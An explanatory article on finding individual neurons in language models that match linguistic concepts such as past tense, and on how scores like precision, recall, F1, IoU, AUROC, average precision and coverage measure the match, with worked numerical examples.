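# Finding neurons that match linguistic concepts in language models, and measuring the match

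## What is a neuron, and what would it mean for one to match a linguistic concept?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, or in some models to a missing token. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and the model represents each one as long lists of numbers that change from layer to layer. A neuron, or unit, is one fixed position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have searched language models for neurons whose activations follow a linguistic concept, meaning a property of words or sentences that someone can label in a text, such as past tense, plural number or subject-verb agreement.

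Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, chooses between "has" and "have" after a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars". One of the 500 neurons with the largest estimated effect on that choice, in layer 30, responds to singular nouns and third-person pronouns. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, mention practical aims for this kind of work, such as controlling bias and removing useless neurons from large models. With AI safety in mind, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat studying a model's internals as a complement to testing its behaviour.

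Two papers can report a "past-tense neuron" and mean different things, because researchers use "neuron" for several kinds of number inside a model and "responds to" for several kinds of claim.

### Where a neuron sits

Take the sentence "The dogs chased a cat" and follow the token "dogs" through one layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The token enters the layer as a vector h of d numbers, where d is 768 in BERT-base (a Google model from 2018 that much of this research studies) and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. This vector is the residual stream: each component of the layer reads it and adds something to it, and nothing overwrites it. Attention comes first. It gathers information from other tokens and adds the result:

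h′ = h + Attn(h)

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) comes next and handles each token separately. It multiplies h′ by a matrix W₁, which gives a longer vector, typically about four times as long as h. It then applies a nonlinear function σ to each number in that longer vector. Finally a second matrix W₂, the down-projection, brings the vector back to d numbers, and the layer adds these to the stream:

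m = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

h_next = h′ + m

Barez and colleagues give the equations in this form, without the normalisation steps. A "neuron" can be a dimension of the residual stream (h, h′ or h_next), a value in the MLP's hidden layer just before the down-projection, or a dimension of the MLP's output m. Some authors also count the dimensions of the attention output.

Only the hidden layer applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. In the residual stream, someone could multiply every vector by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that read from the stream, and the model's outputs would stay exactly the same. Dimension 300 would then hold a blend of the old dimensions, so nothing in the architecture made the old dimension 300 special. This doesn't work in the hidden layer, because mixing the numbers before σ acts on them changes what the network computes.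 *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes that the architecture singles out a privileged basis, and reserves the word "neuron" for those axes. A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

Other papers define a neuron differently. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) count any one dimension of a representation as a neuron, even if the representation is the output of a whole transformer block. By this definition, BERT-base has 9,984 neurons, because it has 768 dimensions in each of 13 layers, counting the input embeddings as the first layer. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count only the hidden MLP neurons, of which BERT-base has 36,864. A neuron under the first definition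 may not be one under the second, so results about one kind don't carry over to the other without further evidence.

Llama and most other current models have a slightly different MLP, with a gate. It computes two projections of h′, passes one of them through a smooth function called SiLU, and multiplies the two number by number:

hidden activations = SiLU(W_gate h′) ⊙ W_up h′

Here ⊙ means multiplication position by position. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Arora and colleagues put a plus or a minus after each neuron's number. Feldhus and Kopf follow the common convention that a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. For a gated neuron, this convention leaves out the negative activations.

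Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent. They read a text one step at a time and carried a state forward. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the state includes a vector of memory cells c, which three gates control. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write the update at step t as

c_t = f ⊙ c_(t−1) + i ⊙ g

h_t = o ⊙ tanh(c_t)

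The gate f controls how much of its old value each cell keeps, i controls how much of the new candidate value g it adds, and o controls how much of the result it passes to the hidden vector h. These operations act on each cell separately, so an LSTM cell has the same sort of fixed identity as a hidden MLP neuron.

| Kind of neuron | How many in one layer | Nonlinear function on each number separately |
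|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream dimension | 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B | no |
| Hidden MLP neuron | 14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B | yes |
| MLP-output dimension | 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B | no |
| LSTM cell | 64 to 512 in the one-layer networks of Karpathy and colleagues | yes |

### From hand inspection to systematic search

The search in language models also began with LSTM cells. Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured passages of text by the value of a single cell. One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks or grew stronger as code became more deeply indented. One quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed the error signal back over no more than 100. The pictures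 are striking, but they show selected cells, and the paper doesn't score how well any cell matches its pattern.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent model with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. They then fitted a simple classifier to the model's cell states and noticed that most of the classifier's weight was on a single unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at 1 while the model generated text, it produced mostly favourable reviews. Fixing it at −1 produced mostly unfavourable reviews, though these sometimes included favourable sentences.

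The sentiment cell matched a property of meaning and was found more or less by luck. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) searched systematically for neurons that match grammatical concepts. They trained a classifier to predict labels such as part of speech from the LSTM states of translation and language models, ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier, and set neurons to zero to check the ranking. They found that determiners and conjunctions depended on fewer neurons than verbs. In 2020, Durrani and colleagues applied the method to BERT and other pre-trained models.

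### Putting labels on text

All these systematic methods need text in which someone has marked the concept. For the example sentence, the marks might look like this:

| | The | dogs | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Tense | – | – | past | – | – |
| Number | – | plural | – | – | singular |

"Chased" has no number label because English uses the same form for one dog or several. The Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of English, puts the same information into single tags, such as NNS for a plural noun and VBD for a past-tense verb. Software can also assign labels. Dalvi and colleagues ran standard taggers over about 24,000 sentences, which takes little work, but any mistake a tagger makes becomes part of the "concept".

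A test can either leave out the words with blank cells in the table or count them as examples without the concept. Both choices are reasonable, but they test different things. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) uses grammatical labels from the Universal Dependencies treebanks in nine languages and includes only words that have the attribute being tested. A test for tense then compares past-tense verbs with other verbs and leaves out words like "cat". A neuron that separated past from present perfectly but also fired on every noun would do very well on this test, but badly on one that compared past-tense verbs with every other token.

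Agreement is even harder to assign to a single token because it is a relation between two words. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have", Arora and colleagues found neurons for the subject noun's number mostly in the middle layers, at the noun and the preposition after it. At "cars", the last token before the verb, they found neurons in very late layers for the number of the verb the model was about to produce. Labeling verb number only on the verb would miss those late-layer neurons.

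Annotators label words, but the model has an activation for each token, and a word can be split into several tokens. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits "bloomed" into "bloom" and "ed". Suppose a neuron takes the value 2.4 on "bloom" and 0.6 on "ed". Antverg and Belinkov average over the pieces of a word, which gives 1.5. Durrani and colleagues keep the last piece, which gives 0.6. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, take the maximum, which gives 2.4. With a firing threshold of 1, the neuron fires on "bloomed" if we use the average or the maximum, but not if we use the last piece. The choice matters for English past tense because the ending is often in the last piece.

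A whole sentence also needs a rule for reducing a neuron's activations to a single value. One can aggregate the activations over all the words, or take the activation at the special token that BERT-style models place at the start of the input to represent the sequence. In a recurrent model, one can use the neuron's value in the final state, as Radford and colleagues did for each review.

### Four claims in one sentence

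"This neuron represents past tense" can mean any of four things. It may mean only that the neuron's activation correlates with the labels, so that it tends to be higher on past-tense verbs than on other tokens. It may mean that the neuron fires only on past-tense verbs; the share of its firings that occur on past-tense verbs is its precision. It may mean that the neuron fires on every past-tense verb; the share of past-tense verbs on which it fires is its recall. Or it may mean that the model uses this activation when it produces past-tense text, which is a claim about the model more than the neuron.

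One of these claims can easily be true without the others. A neuron that fires only on "was" has perfect precision for past-tense verbs but poor recall, while one that fires on every verb of any tense has perfect recall but poor precision. Both neurons' activations correlate with the concept, but this doesn't show that the model uses them.

Huang and colleagues tested short descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the best 0.6%, where activations simulated from the description had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the real ones. On average, these neurons fired on only 64% of the test strings that fitted their description, and only 50% of their firings were on strings that fitted. The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall because it treats the description as a prediction of the neuron's firing. If the neuron is instead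 treated as a detector of the concept, the names swap. The correlation was calculated from only ten text excerpts per neuron, five with its highest activations and five random ones. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description reads "the years 2000 and 2001", ten excerpts will almost never reveal the error, because excerpts containing "2001" are so rare.

To test the fourth claim, the team gave the model prompts such as "The year after Y is", replaced one neuron's activation with its value for a different year, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions to the output.

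Antverg and Belinkov distinguish between encoded and used information. Information is encoded if a classifier, or a simple threshold, can recover it from the activations. It is used if changing the activations changes the model's predictions for that attribute, and ideally for nothing else. For example, the predicted verb should change tense but keep its number and meaning. In their experiments on multilingual models, encoded and used information overlapped only partly. This can happen because a hidden MLP neuron influences the rest of the model only by adding one column of W₂, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. If nothing downstream is sensitive to that column, the neuron can track past tense perfectly without affecting the model's predictions.

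### Two directions of search

Sajjad and colleagues use "neuron search" for starting from a concept and looking for neurons that match it, and "concept search" for starting from a neuron and looking for a concept. Neuron search needs labelled text and returns a ranking of neurons, for instance by how well their firings overlap with the labels. In older versions of concept search, a person looks at the passages on which a neuron is most active and guesses what they have in common. In newer work, a language model writes the description.

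Starting from a concept and looking for its best neuron can give a different answer from starting from a neuron and looking for its best concept. For example, a model might have no dedicated past-tense neuron, but have one that fires on all verbs and slightly more strongly on past-tense ones. A search for past tense may well rank this neuron first, since some neuron has to come first, while a search that starts from the neuron would label it "verb". A high rank is therefore weak evidence without a measure of how good the match is in absolute terms. Similarly, a good label for a neuron doesn't show that the model has no better neuron for the same concept.

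Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so no single label is enough to describe them. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. The layer gives these features nearly perpendicular directions, so one neuron takes part in representing many of them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models.

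## How is a single neuron scored against a single concept?

To score a neuron against a concept, a researcher needs two lists of equal length. One holds the neuron's activation on each token of a labelled corpus. The other holds a 1 for each token that carries the concept and a 0 for each token that doesn't. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, reviewed 19 studies and wrote nearly all of the scores used in them as functions of two such lists. Some scores use a threshold to convert each activation to "fires" or "doesn't fire" before comparing the lists, while others use the activations directly.

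### Counting hits and misses

With a threshold, every token in the corpus falls into one of four cells:

| | Token carries the concept | Token doesn't carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Neuron doesn't fire | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The common scores are ratios of these counts:

precision P = TP / (TP + FP)

recall R = TP / (TP + FN)

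F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of tokens where the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Neither score counts true negatives, which is an advantage for rare concepts because true negatives make up most of the corpus and would dominate the score. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) chose F1 as their main score in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* because they care more about a concept's presence than its absence.

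Oikarinen and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, swap the names "precision" and "recall", so their "recall" is the precision defined here. The swap doesn't change F1 or IoU.

F1 and IoU are also closer to each other than they look. Dividing the union by the intersection gives

1/IoU = (TP + FP)/TP + (TP + FN)/TP − 1 = 1/P + 1/R − 1

and the definition of F1 rearranges to 2/F1 = 1/P + 1/R. Putting the two together gives 2/F1 = 1/IoU + 1, or

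F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU)

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so the two always rank neurons in the same order. Their values differ, however. An IoU of 0.50 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67, so readers need to convert one score before comparing an IoU in one paper with an F1 in another. The equation for 1/IoU also shows that IoU cannot exceed precision or recall.

### Three neurons and one concept

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 tokens, of which 500 are past-tense verbs, and three neurons behave as follows.

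| Neuron | Fires on | Of these, past tense | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 57 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| B | 900 | 450 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| C | 400 | 340 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Precision ranks the neurons A, C, B, recall ranks them B, C, A, and IoU ranks them C, B, A. A is the best of the three for inferring from a firing that the word is a past-tense verb, while B is the best if missing a past-tense verb is the worse mistake. C is the closest match overall, but it misses 160 past-tense verbs and fires on 60 tokens that aren't past-tense verbs. Accuracy, the share of all tokens in the TP and TN cells, would be useless here because a neuron that never fired would score 95%, the same as neuron B.

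Real neurons can have high recall and low precision, or the reverse. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, Gurnee and colleagues looked for hidden MLP neurons that match passive verbs and found one in layer 8 with high recall and low precision. It fired on all the passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on some past participles that modify nouns. They also searched for neurons that match verbs in general and found one in layer 9 with high precision and low recall. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or on participles in certain grammatical roles. Neither neuron's firing matched a standard grammatical category. Gurnee and colleagues take high recall with low precision as a hint that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, and high precision with low recall as a hint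 that it responds to something narrower.

Precision also depends on how many tokens without the concept are in the test set. Suppose a researcher balances the test set by keeping all 500 past-tense verbs and randomly drawing only 500 of the 9,500 other tokens. Neuron B's false positives fall from 450 to about 24, which raises its precision from 0.50 to 0.95 and its IoU from 0.47 to 0.86. Neuron C's IoU rises only to 0.68, so B now scores higher than C.

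Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95 on their test data, but less than half of its firings were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare among tokens outside paper titles that they hardly affected the score. A high F1 therefore means little unless we know how the negative examples were chosen.

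### Where to put the threshold

All of the numbers above depend on the activation threshold for counting a neuron as firing. Lowering neuron C's threshold until the neuron fired on 700 tokens, 430 of them past-tense verbs, would reduce its precision to 0.61, raise its recall to 0.86 and reduce its IoU from 0.61 to 0.56.

Zero is the natural threshold for neurons that use the ReLU function, which replaces every negative input with zero. Another option is to set each neuron's threshold so that the neuron fires on a fixed share of the data. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) used the top 0.5% of activations for an image model and a threshold of zero for a language model with ReLU neurons.

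Using a fixed share of tokens makes neurons comparable, but it also limits the score. In the example corpus, the top 0.5% is 50 tokens, while 500 tokens are past-tense verbs. Even if all 50 were past-tense verbs, the neuron's IoU would be only 0.10. When a neuron fires on fewer tokens than carry the concept, its IoU can be at most the number of tokens it fires on divided by the number that carry the concept. A fixed share therefore favours concepts that are about as rare as the share itself, whatever the neuron responds to.

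One can also tune the threshold on labelled data. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a classifier that sees only one neuron, which amounts to choosing a direction and a cut-off, and calculated F1 on held-out text. Held-out text is needed because a cut-off chosen to maximise the score on some text will score better there than on other text. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned a single percentile for whole sets of neurons and concluded that it is hard to find one that suits them all. They add that thresholding discards information, since a token just above the cut-off counts as much as one with ten times the activation.

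### Scores that need no threshold

The simplest alternative is the difference of means:

D = (mean activation on past-tense verbs) − (mean activation on all other tokens)

D is the neuron's mean activation when the concept is present minus its mean activation when the concept is absent. It does not account for spread. Two neurons can have the same D even if one's activations stay within 0.1 of the two means and the other's scatter by 5, though only the first separates tokens with the concept from tokens without it. D also depends on scale. If one neuron's activations are all ten times another's, its D is ten times as large, even though it matches the concept no better. Gurnee and colleagues used D as a coarse filter to reduce the number of neurons before fitting their classifiers.

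Antverg and Belinkov extended the difference of means to attributes with more than two values and called the result Probeless, because it needs no trained probe. For each value z of an attribute such as tense, they average the neuron's activation over all words with that value, which gives q(z). The neuron's score is the sum of the gaps between these averages:

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, over all pairs of values z and z′

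In a language with three tenses, a neuron that averages 2.0 on past-tense verbs and 0.5 on present and future verbs scores 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 3. A neuron that averages 2.0 on present-tense verbs and 0.5 on the other two also scores 3. Probeless ranks neurons by their sensitivity to tense as a whole, so a neuron near the top may not track the past tense in particular. Probeless is very quick because it requires only averaging and sorting.

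Pearson correlation deals with the problem of scale. If a is the activation, c the label and σ a standard deviation, then

r = mean of (a − ā)(c − c̄) / (σₐ σ_c)

For 0/1 labels this simplifies. Writing π for the share of tokens that carry the concept,

r = √(π(1 − π)) · D / σₐ

For a given concept, the square root is the same for every neuron, so ranking neurons by correlation is the same as ranking them by the difference of means divided by the neuron's standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when comparing neurons from different layers, because the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, as Sajjad and colleagues point out. Correlation can also handle graded labels, such as the share of annotators who see the concept in a sentence. But it measures only linear relationships, and a few very large activations can dominate it.

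A different approach keeps only the order of the activations. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) comes from sliding the threshold from the highest activation to the lowest and plotting recall against the false-positive rate, FP/(FP + TN). The area equals a probability:

AUROC = probability that a random past-tense verb has a higher activation than a random other token, with ties counting half

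A neuron unrelated to the concept gets an AUROC of 0.5. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) used AUROC on protein language models, whose tokens are amino acids. They scored every important MLP neuron against a list of concepts, such as "positively charged amino acid", and assigned each neuron the concept with the highest AUROC. For part of their analysis, they counted a neuron as linked to its concept if its AUROC was above 0.75. A neuron can pass this threshold even if nearly a quarter of the comparisons between tokens are wrong.

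AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the concept is, so for a rare concept it can be high even when the neuron's strongest activations are all on the wrong tokens. Suppose 500 of 10,000 tokens are past-tense verbs, and a neuron's 475 highest activations are on other tokens, with the 500 verbs immediately after. Each verb outranks 9,025 of the 9,500 other tokens, so the AUROC is 0.95.

Average precision captures that failure. It sorts the tokens by activation, calculates the precision at each point where the list reaches another past-tense verb, and averages the results:

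AP = (1/n) Σ k / rank(k), for k = 1 to n

Here n is the number of past-tense verbs and rank(k) is the position of the k-th one in the list. Average precision is a standard way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve. For the neuron with 475 wrong tokens at the top, it is about 0.32. A random ordering would score about 0.05, the share of tokens that carry the concept, so average precision is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

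*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumption, held by many machine-learning researchers, that the precision-recall curve is the better choice for rare classes. Suppose a wrong token is ranked directly above a past-tense verb, and the two trade places. AUROC rises by the same tiny amount wherever in the list this happens, while average precision rises over a thousand times more at the very top than around position 1,000. Whether this extra weight on the top of the list is desirable depends on the purpose, but it seems reasonable for a neuron treated as a detector, because high activations are the ones that count as firing. McDermott and colleagues also warn that the area under the precision-recall curve can favour improvements in groups where positive labels are common. So in a corpus that mixed novels with instruction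 manuals, it could favour a past-tense neuron that works well only in the novels, where past-tense verbs are more common.

Mutual information, finally, measures how much knowing the neuron's state reduces uncertainty about the label. With a threshold it is

I = Σ p(f, c) log₂ [ p(f, c) / (p(f) p(c)) ], over the four cells

where f is firing or not firing and c is the label. With raw activations, the researcher first has to sort them into bins or estimate their distribution. Mutual information doesn't depend on direction: a neuron that fires on everything except past-tense verbs has as much of it as one that fires on nothing else.

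Computing all of these scores from the 0/1 firings of neurons A, B and C, instead of their activations, makes the differences between the scores easier to see.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.023 | 0.152 | 0.145 |
| Average precision | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Correlation | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

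B scores higher on the difference of means and on AUROC because both treat its 450 false positives as a share of the 9,500 tokens that aren't past-tense verbs, which is under 5%. Average precision penalizes the false positives more because it compares them with B's true positives, and half of B's firings are wrong. B also scores slightly higher on mutual information, since a token on which B doesn't fire is almost certainly not a past-tense verb.

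### Expert units

Average precision has become a common way to search for neurons since *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) used it to define "expert units", neurons that classify a concept well by themselves. For each of 1,641 concepts, Suau et al. collected between 100 and 1,000 sentences that contain the concept and up to 1,000 that don't. They ranked the sentences by a unit's highest activation in each one, then calculated the average precision of that ranking. Taking the maximum gives one number for a sentence of any length, but a long sentence has more chances to produce a high value.

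The concepts were all word senses from the dictionary database WordNet. For 1,344 of them, the negative sentences lacked the keyword. For the other 297, the negative sentences contained the same word with another meaning, such as "note" as a reminder rather than "note" in music. In RoBERTa-large, a language model with a reported 221,184 units, the best unit for most of the 1,344 easier concepts had an average precision above 0.90, and the median concept had seven units at 0.95 or more. The best scores for the same-word concepts varied widely, and many of these concepts had no good unit. A unit that only detects the keyword would score perfectly on the easier concepts, so the high scores there are weak evidence that units respond to meaning.

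Suau and colleagues treated the outputs of four linear layers in each transformer block as units, two in the attention part and two in the MLP. In GPT-2 large, the layer that produces the hidden MLP neurons had good units for more than ten times as many concepts as either of the layers that write back to the residual stream, though it has only four times as many units as each of them. This fits the idea that concepts line up with single neurons more readily where the architecture singles out a basis.

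Later work has applied the same score in different ways. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, calculated it for 200 word senses in sentences translated into many languages, using the MLP neurons of the multilingual model BLOOM-560M at different points in its training. To compare two languages, they correlated all neurons' scores in one language with their scores in the other, without setting a cut-off. The correlation was weak at training step 1,000 and much stronger by step 400,000, as the same neurons came to predict the same concept in different languages.

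*NeuronMoE* (2026) looks for neurons specific to one language and takes the 1,000 with the highest average precision among those scoring above 0.5. How strict that threshold is depends on the share of sentences in the target language, since a random ordering already scores about 0.5 if half of them are. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) ranked neurons by how well their values at the last token separated 60 questionnaire statements about five personality traits. They took the top 1,000 for each trait to see which layers contained them, and for some experiments the top 30% of a layer or of the model.

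### Neurons that signal by going negative

Current models mostly use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU instead of ReLU. These functions turn a moderately negative input, or pre-activation, into a small negative output, where ReLU would output zero, so negative values can carry information. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that zeroing only the negative pre-activations of certain neurons sharply worsened models' results on grammar tests and affected other tasks less.

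Suppose a neuron stays near zero on most tokens and drops to −0.2 on past-tense verbs. With a threshold at zero, its recall is zero. Its AUROC is close to 0, its correlation is strongly negative, and its average precision is below that of a random ordering. A search that keeps the highest scores would therefore put one of the model's best past-tense neurons at the bottom of the list. Taking the absolute value of the score, as Probeless does, solves this problem for the difference of means and for correlation. Flipping the sign of the activations changes an AUROC of x to 1 − x. Average precision can't be converted this way, so one has to recalculate it on the flipped activations.

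In a gated neuron, the positive and negative activations may follow different concepts, and a score that combines them can miss a relationship entirely. If a neuron had an activation of +3 on half of the past-tense verbs, −3 on the other half, and zero everywhere else, its difference of means and correlation would be zero and its AUROC would be 0.5, but mutual information calculated on binned activations would be at its maximum.

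A neuron may also respond to a concept with activations in a middle range. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) calculates IoU for activations between a lower and an upper threshold, so a neuron can have one label for its strongest activations and another for its moderate ones.

### Labels made of several concepts

A neuron may respond to something that the corpus has no single label for. Suppose that 350 of neuron B's 450 false positives are past participles, such as "broken" in "has broken", and that the corpus contains 400 past participles in total. The combined label "past-tense verb OR past participle" then covers 900 tokens, and B fires on 800 of them. The IoU rises from 0.47 for "past-tense verb" alone to 0.80, which makes B a good match for the combined label.

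Mu and Andreas automated the search for such formulas, which combine labels with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. The program scores all single concepts by IoU and keeps the best ten. It then extends each one with every other concept in every allowed way, scores the results, and keeps the best ten again. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

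Their language example was natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They studied 1,024 ReLU neurons in the last hidden layer of a classifier that reads both sentences with an LSTM. They labeled 10,000 sentence pairs with concepts based on which of the 2,000 most common words and which parts of speech each sentence contained, and on how many words the two sentences shared.

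Many of the formulas described crude rules. Unit 15 roughly matched pairs in which the hypothesis contained "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits" and the premise didn't contain "sits", with an IoU of 0.24. The best formula for unit 39, with an IoU of 0.47, required "nobody" in the hypothesis and excluded a few things in the premise. Mu and Andreas used this formula to cause an error. Given the premise that three women prepare a meal in a kitchen, the model correctly predicted that it implies "The ladies are cooking". When they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model predicted a contradiction, although the premise leaves open whether anyone else is cooking. Neurons with higher IoU also tended to be active on pairs where the model was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60), presumably because simple rules about words are poor guides to what a sentence implies.

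The formula with the highest IoU among Mu and Andreas's examples explains almost nothing. It scored 0.59 for Unit 473, which they marked "unclear". The formula requires a noun in the premise, which nearly every premise has, and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis. If a neuron fires on 60% of all pairs, a label that is true of every pair has an IoU of 0.60 with it. For neurons that fire often, IoU therefore needs to be compared with the IoU of such a label.

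Allowing longer formulas can't lower the IoU if the search may keep the best formula found so far. In the image model, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and in the language example it was still rising beyond length 30. Some of that gain may come from fitting chance patterns in the corpus, which is why Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a label on data that wasn't used to choose it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, place these formulas among the most abstract kinds of explanation, which are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less closely.

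Beam search can also miss the best formula. Suppose a neuron fires only on plural nouns that are the subject of a sentence. "Plural" and "subject" each cover many more tokens than the neuron fires on, so both may have a low IoU and drop out in the first round, before the program tries them together. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) breaks IoU into parts that give an upper limit on the score of any extension of a formula. The search can then discard whole families of formulas without losing the best one. Even the best formula can use only labelled concepts, and it describes when a neuron fires but not what the model does with the activation.

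## What do coverage terms add to an alignment score?

Suppose one neuron fires on 250 of the 500 past-tense verbs in the example corpus and on nothing else, while another fires on all 500 and on 500 other tokens. Both have an IoU of 0.50, but the first misses half of the concept and the second is wrong half the time. Coverage terms separate these two errors. Unfortunately, researchers use the word "coverage" in both directions: for the share of the concept that a neuron catches, and for the share of a neuron's firing that the concept accounts for. (In software testing, "neuron coverage" means something else, the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates, as Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Antidote or Placebo?*.)

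### Four coverage formulas

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, by La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, gives formulas for coverage in both directions. Write M(x) for the places in sample x where the neuron's activation falls within a chosen range, and S(x) for the places that carry the label. In an image the places are pixels. In text they would be tokens, and a sample would be a sentence or a longer passage. With sums over all samples, the formulas are

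detection accuracy = Σ |M(x) ∩ S(x)| / Σ |S(x)|

activation coverage = Σ |M(x) ∩ S(x)| / Σ |M(x)|

sample coverage = (samples where M and S overlap) / (samples where the label occurs)

explanation coverage = (samples where M and S overlap) / (samples where the neuron fires)

All four are versions of recall or precision, with the neuron treated as a detector of the concept:

| Measure | Equivalent | Counted by |
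|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | recall | token |
| Activation coverage | precision | token |
| Sample coverage | recall | passage |
| Explanation coverage | precision | passage |

The paper's description of the last formula is misleading. It says that high explanation coverage means the neuron fires when the input includes the label, which would be recall, but the formula divides by the number of samples where the neuron fires, so it is precision. La Rosa's 2024 thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, gives the same formula and describes it in almost the same words it uses for sample coverage, so it is safer to rely on the formulas than on the descriptions.

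Detection accuracy is recall and activation coverage is precision, so together they determine IoU. They add nothing when precision and recall are already reported, but they add a lot when only IoU is reported, because many different pairs of precision and recall give the same IoU.

### One firing in a long passage

The two measures that count by passage give a passage full credit if the neuron fires on even one instance of the concept in it. Suppose the example corpus has 100 passages of 100 tokens, and each passage contains five past-tense verbs. Neuron A fires on 60 tokens, including 57 of the 500 verbs, so its recall is 0.11. Its sample coverage is 0.57 if those 57 verbs are in different passages, but only 0.12 if they are all in 12 passages, even though its recall is the same.

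Sample coverage also rises with the length of the passages. Consider a neuron that fires at random on 5% of all tokens, so that its precision and recall for past-tense verbs are both 0.05. In a passage with five such verbs, the chance that it fires on at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

If the passages are 1,000 tokens long and contain 50 past-tense verbs each, the chance is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Cutting the corpus into longer passages raises the neuron's sample coverage from 0.23 to 0.92. Its explanation coverage rises just as much, because the neuron fires somewhere in nearly every passage.

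Counting by passage makes more sense for a concept that belongs to a whole text, such as "unfavourable review". Every token of the review carries the label, so a neuron would have to fire on every token to get a detection accuracy of 1, even though firing once might be enough to identify the review. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco saw a similar effect with Network Dissection, an earlier method that gives each neuron in an image model the concept with the highest IoU. Most of its labels were for scenes, which cover a whole image. The average sample coverage was 0.58, but the average detection accuracy was only 0.15.

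### From images to text

The paper's experiments all use image models, and according to the paper, other kinds of data might lead to different findings. The formulas still apply to text because they require only two sets of positions.

Position is harder to handle in text, however, because a transformer can hold information about a word at the token after it, as Arora and colleagues found for the number of a subject noun. A neuron that fired on the token after every past-tense verb and nowhere else would score zero on all four measures unless two such verbs stood side by side. Even the measures that count by passage require the neuron to fire on a labelled token. A researcher can get around this by moving the labels one token to the right or, as Suau and colleagues did, by labelling whole sentences and taking the neuron's highest activation in each.

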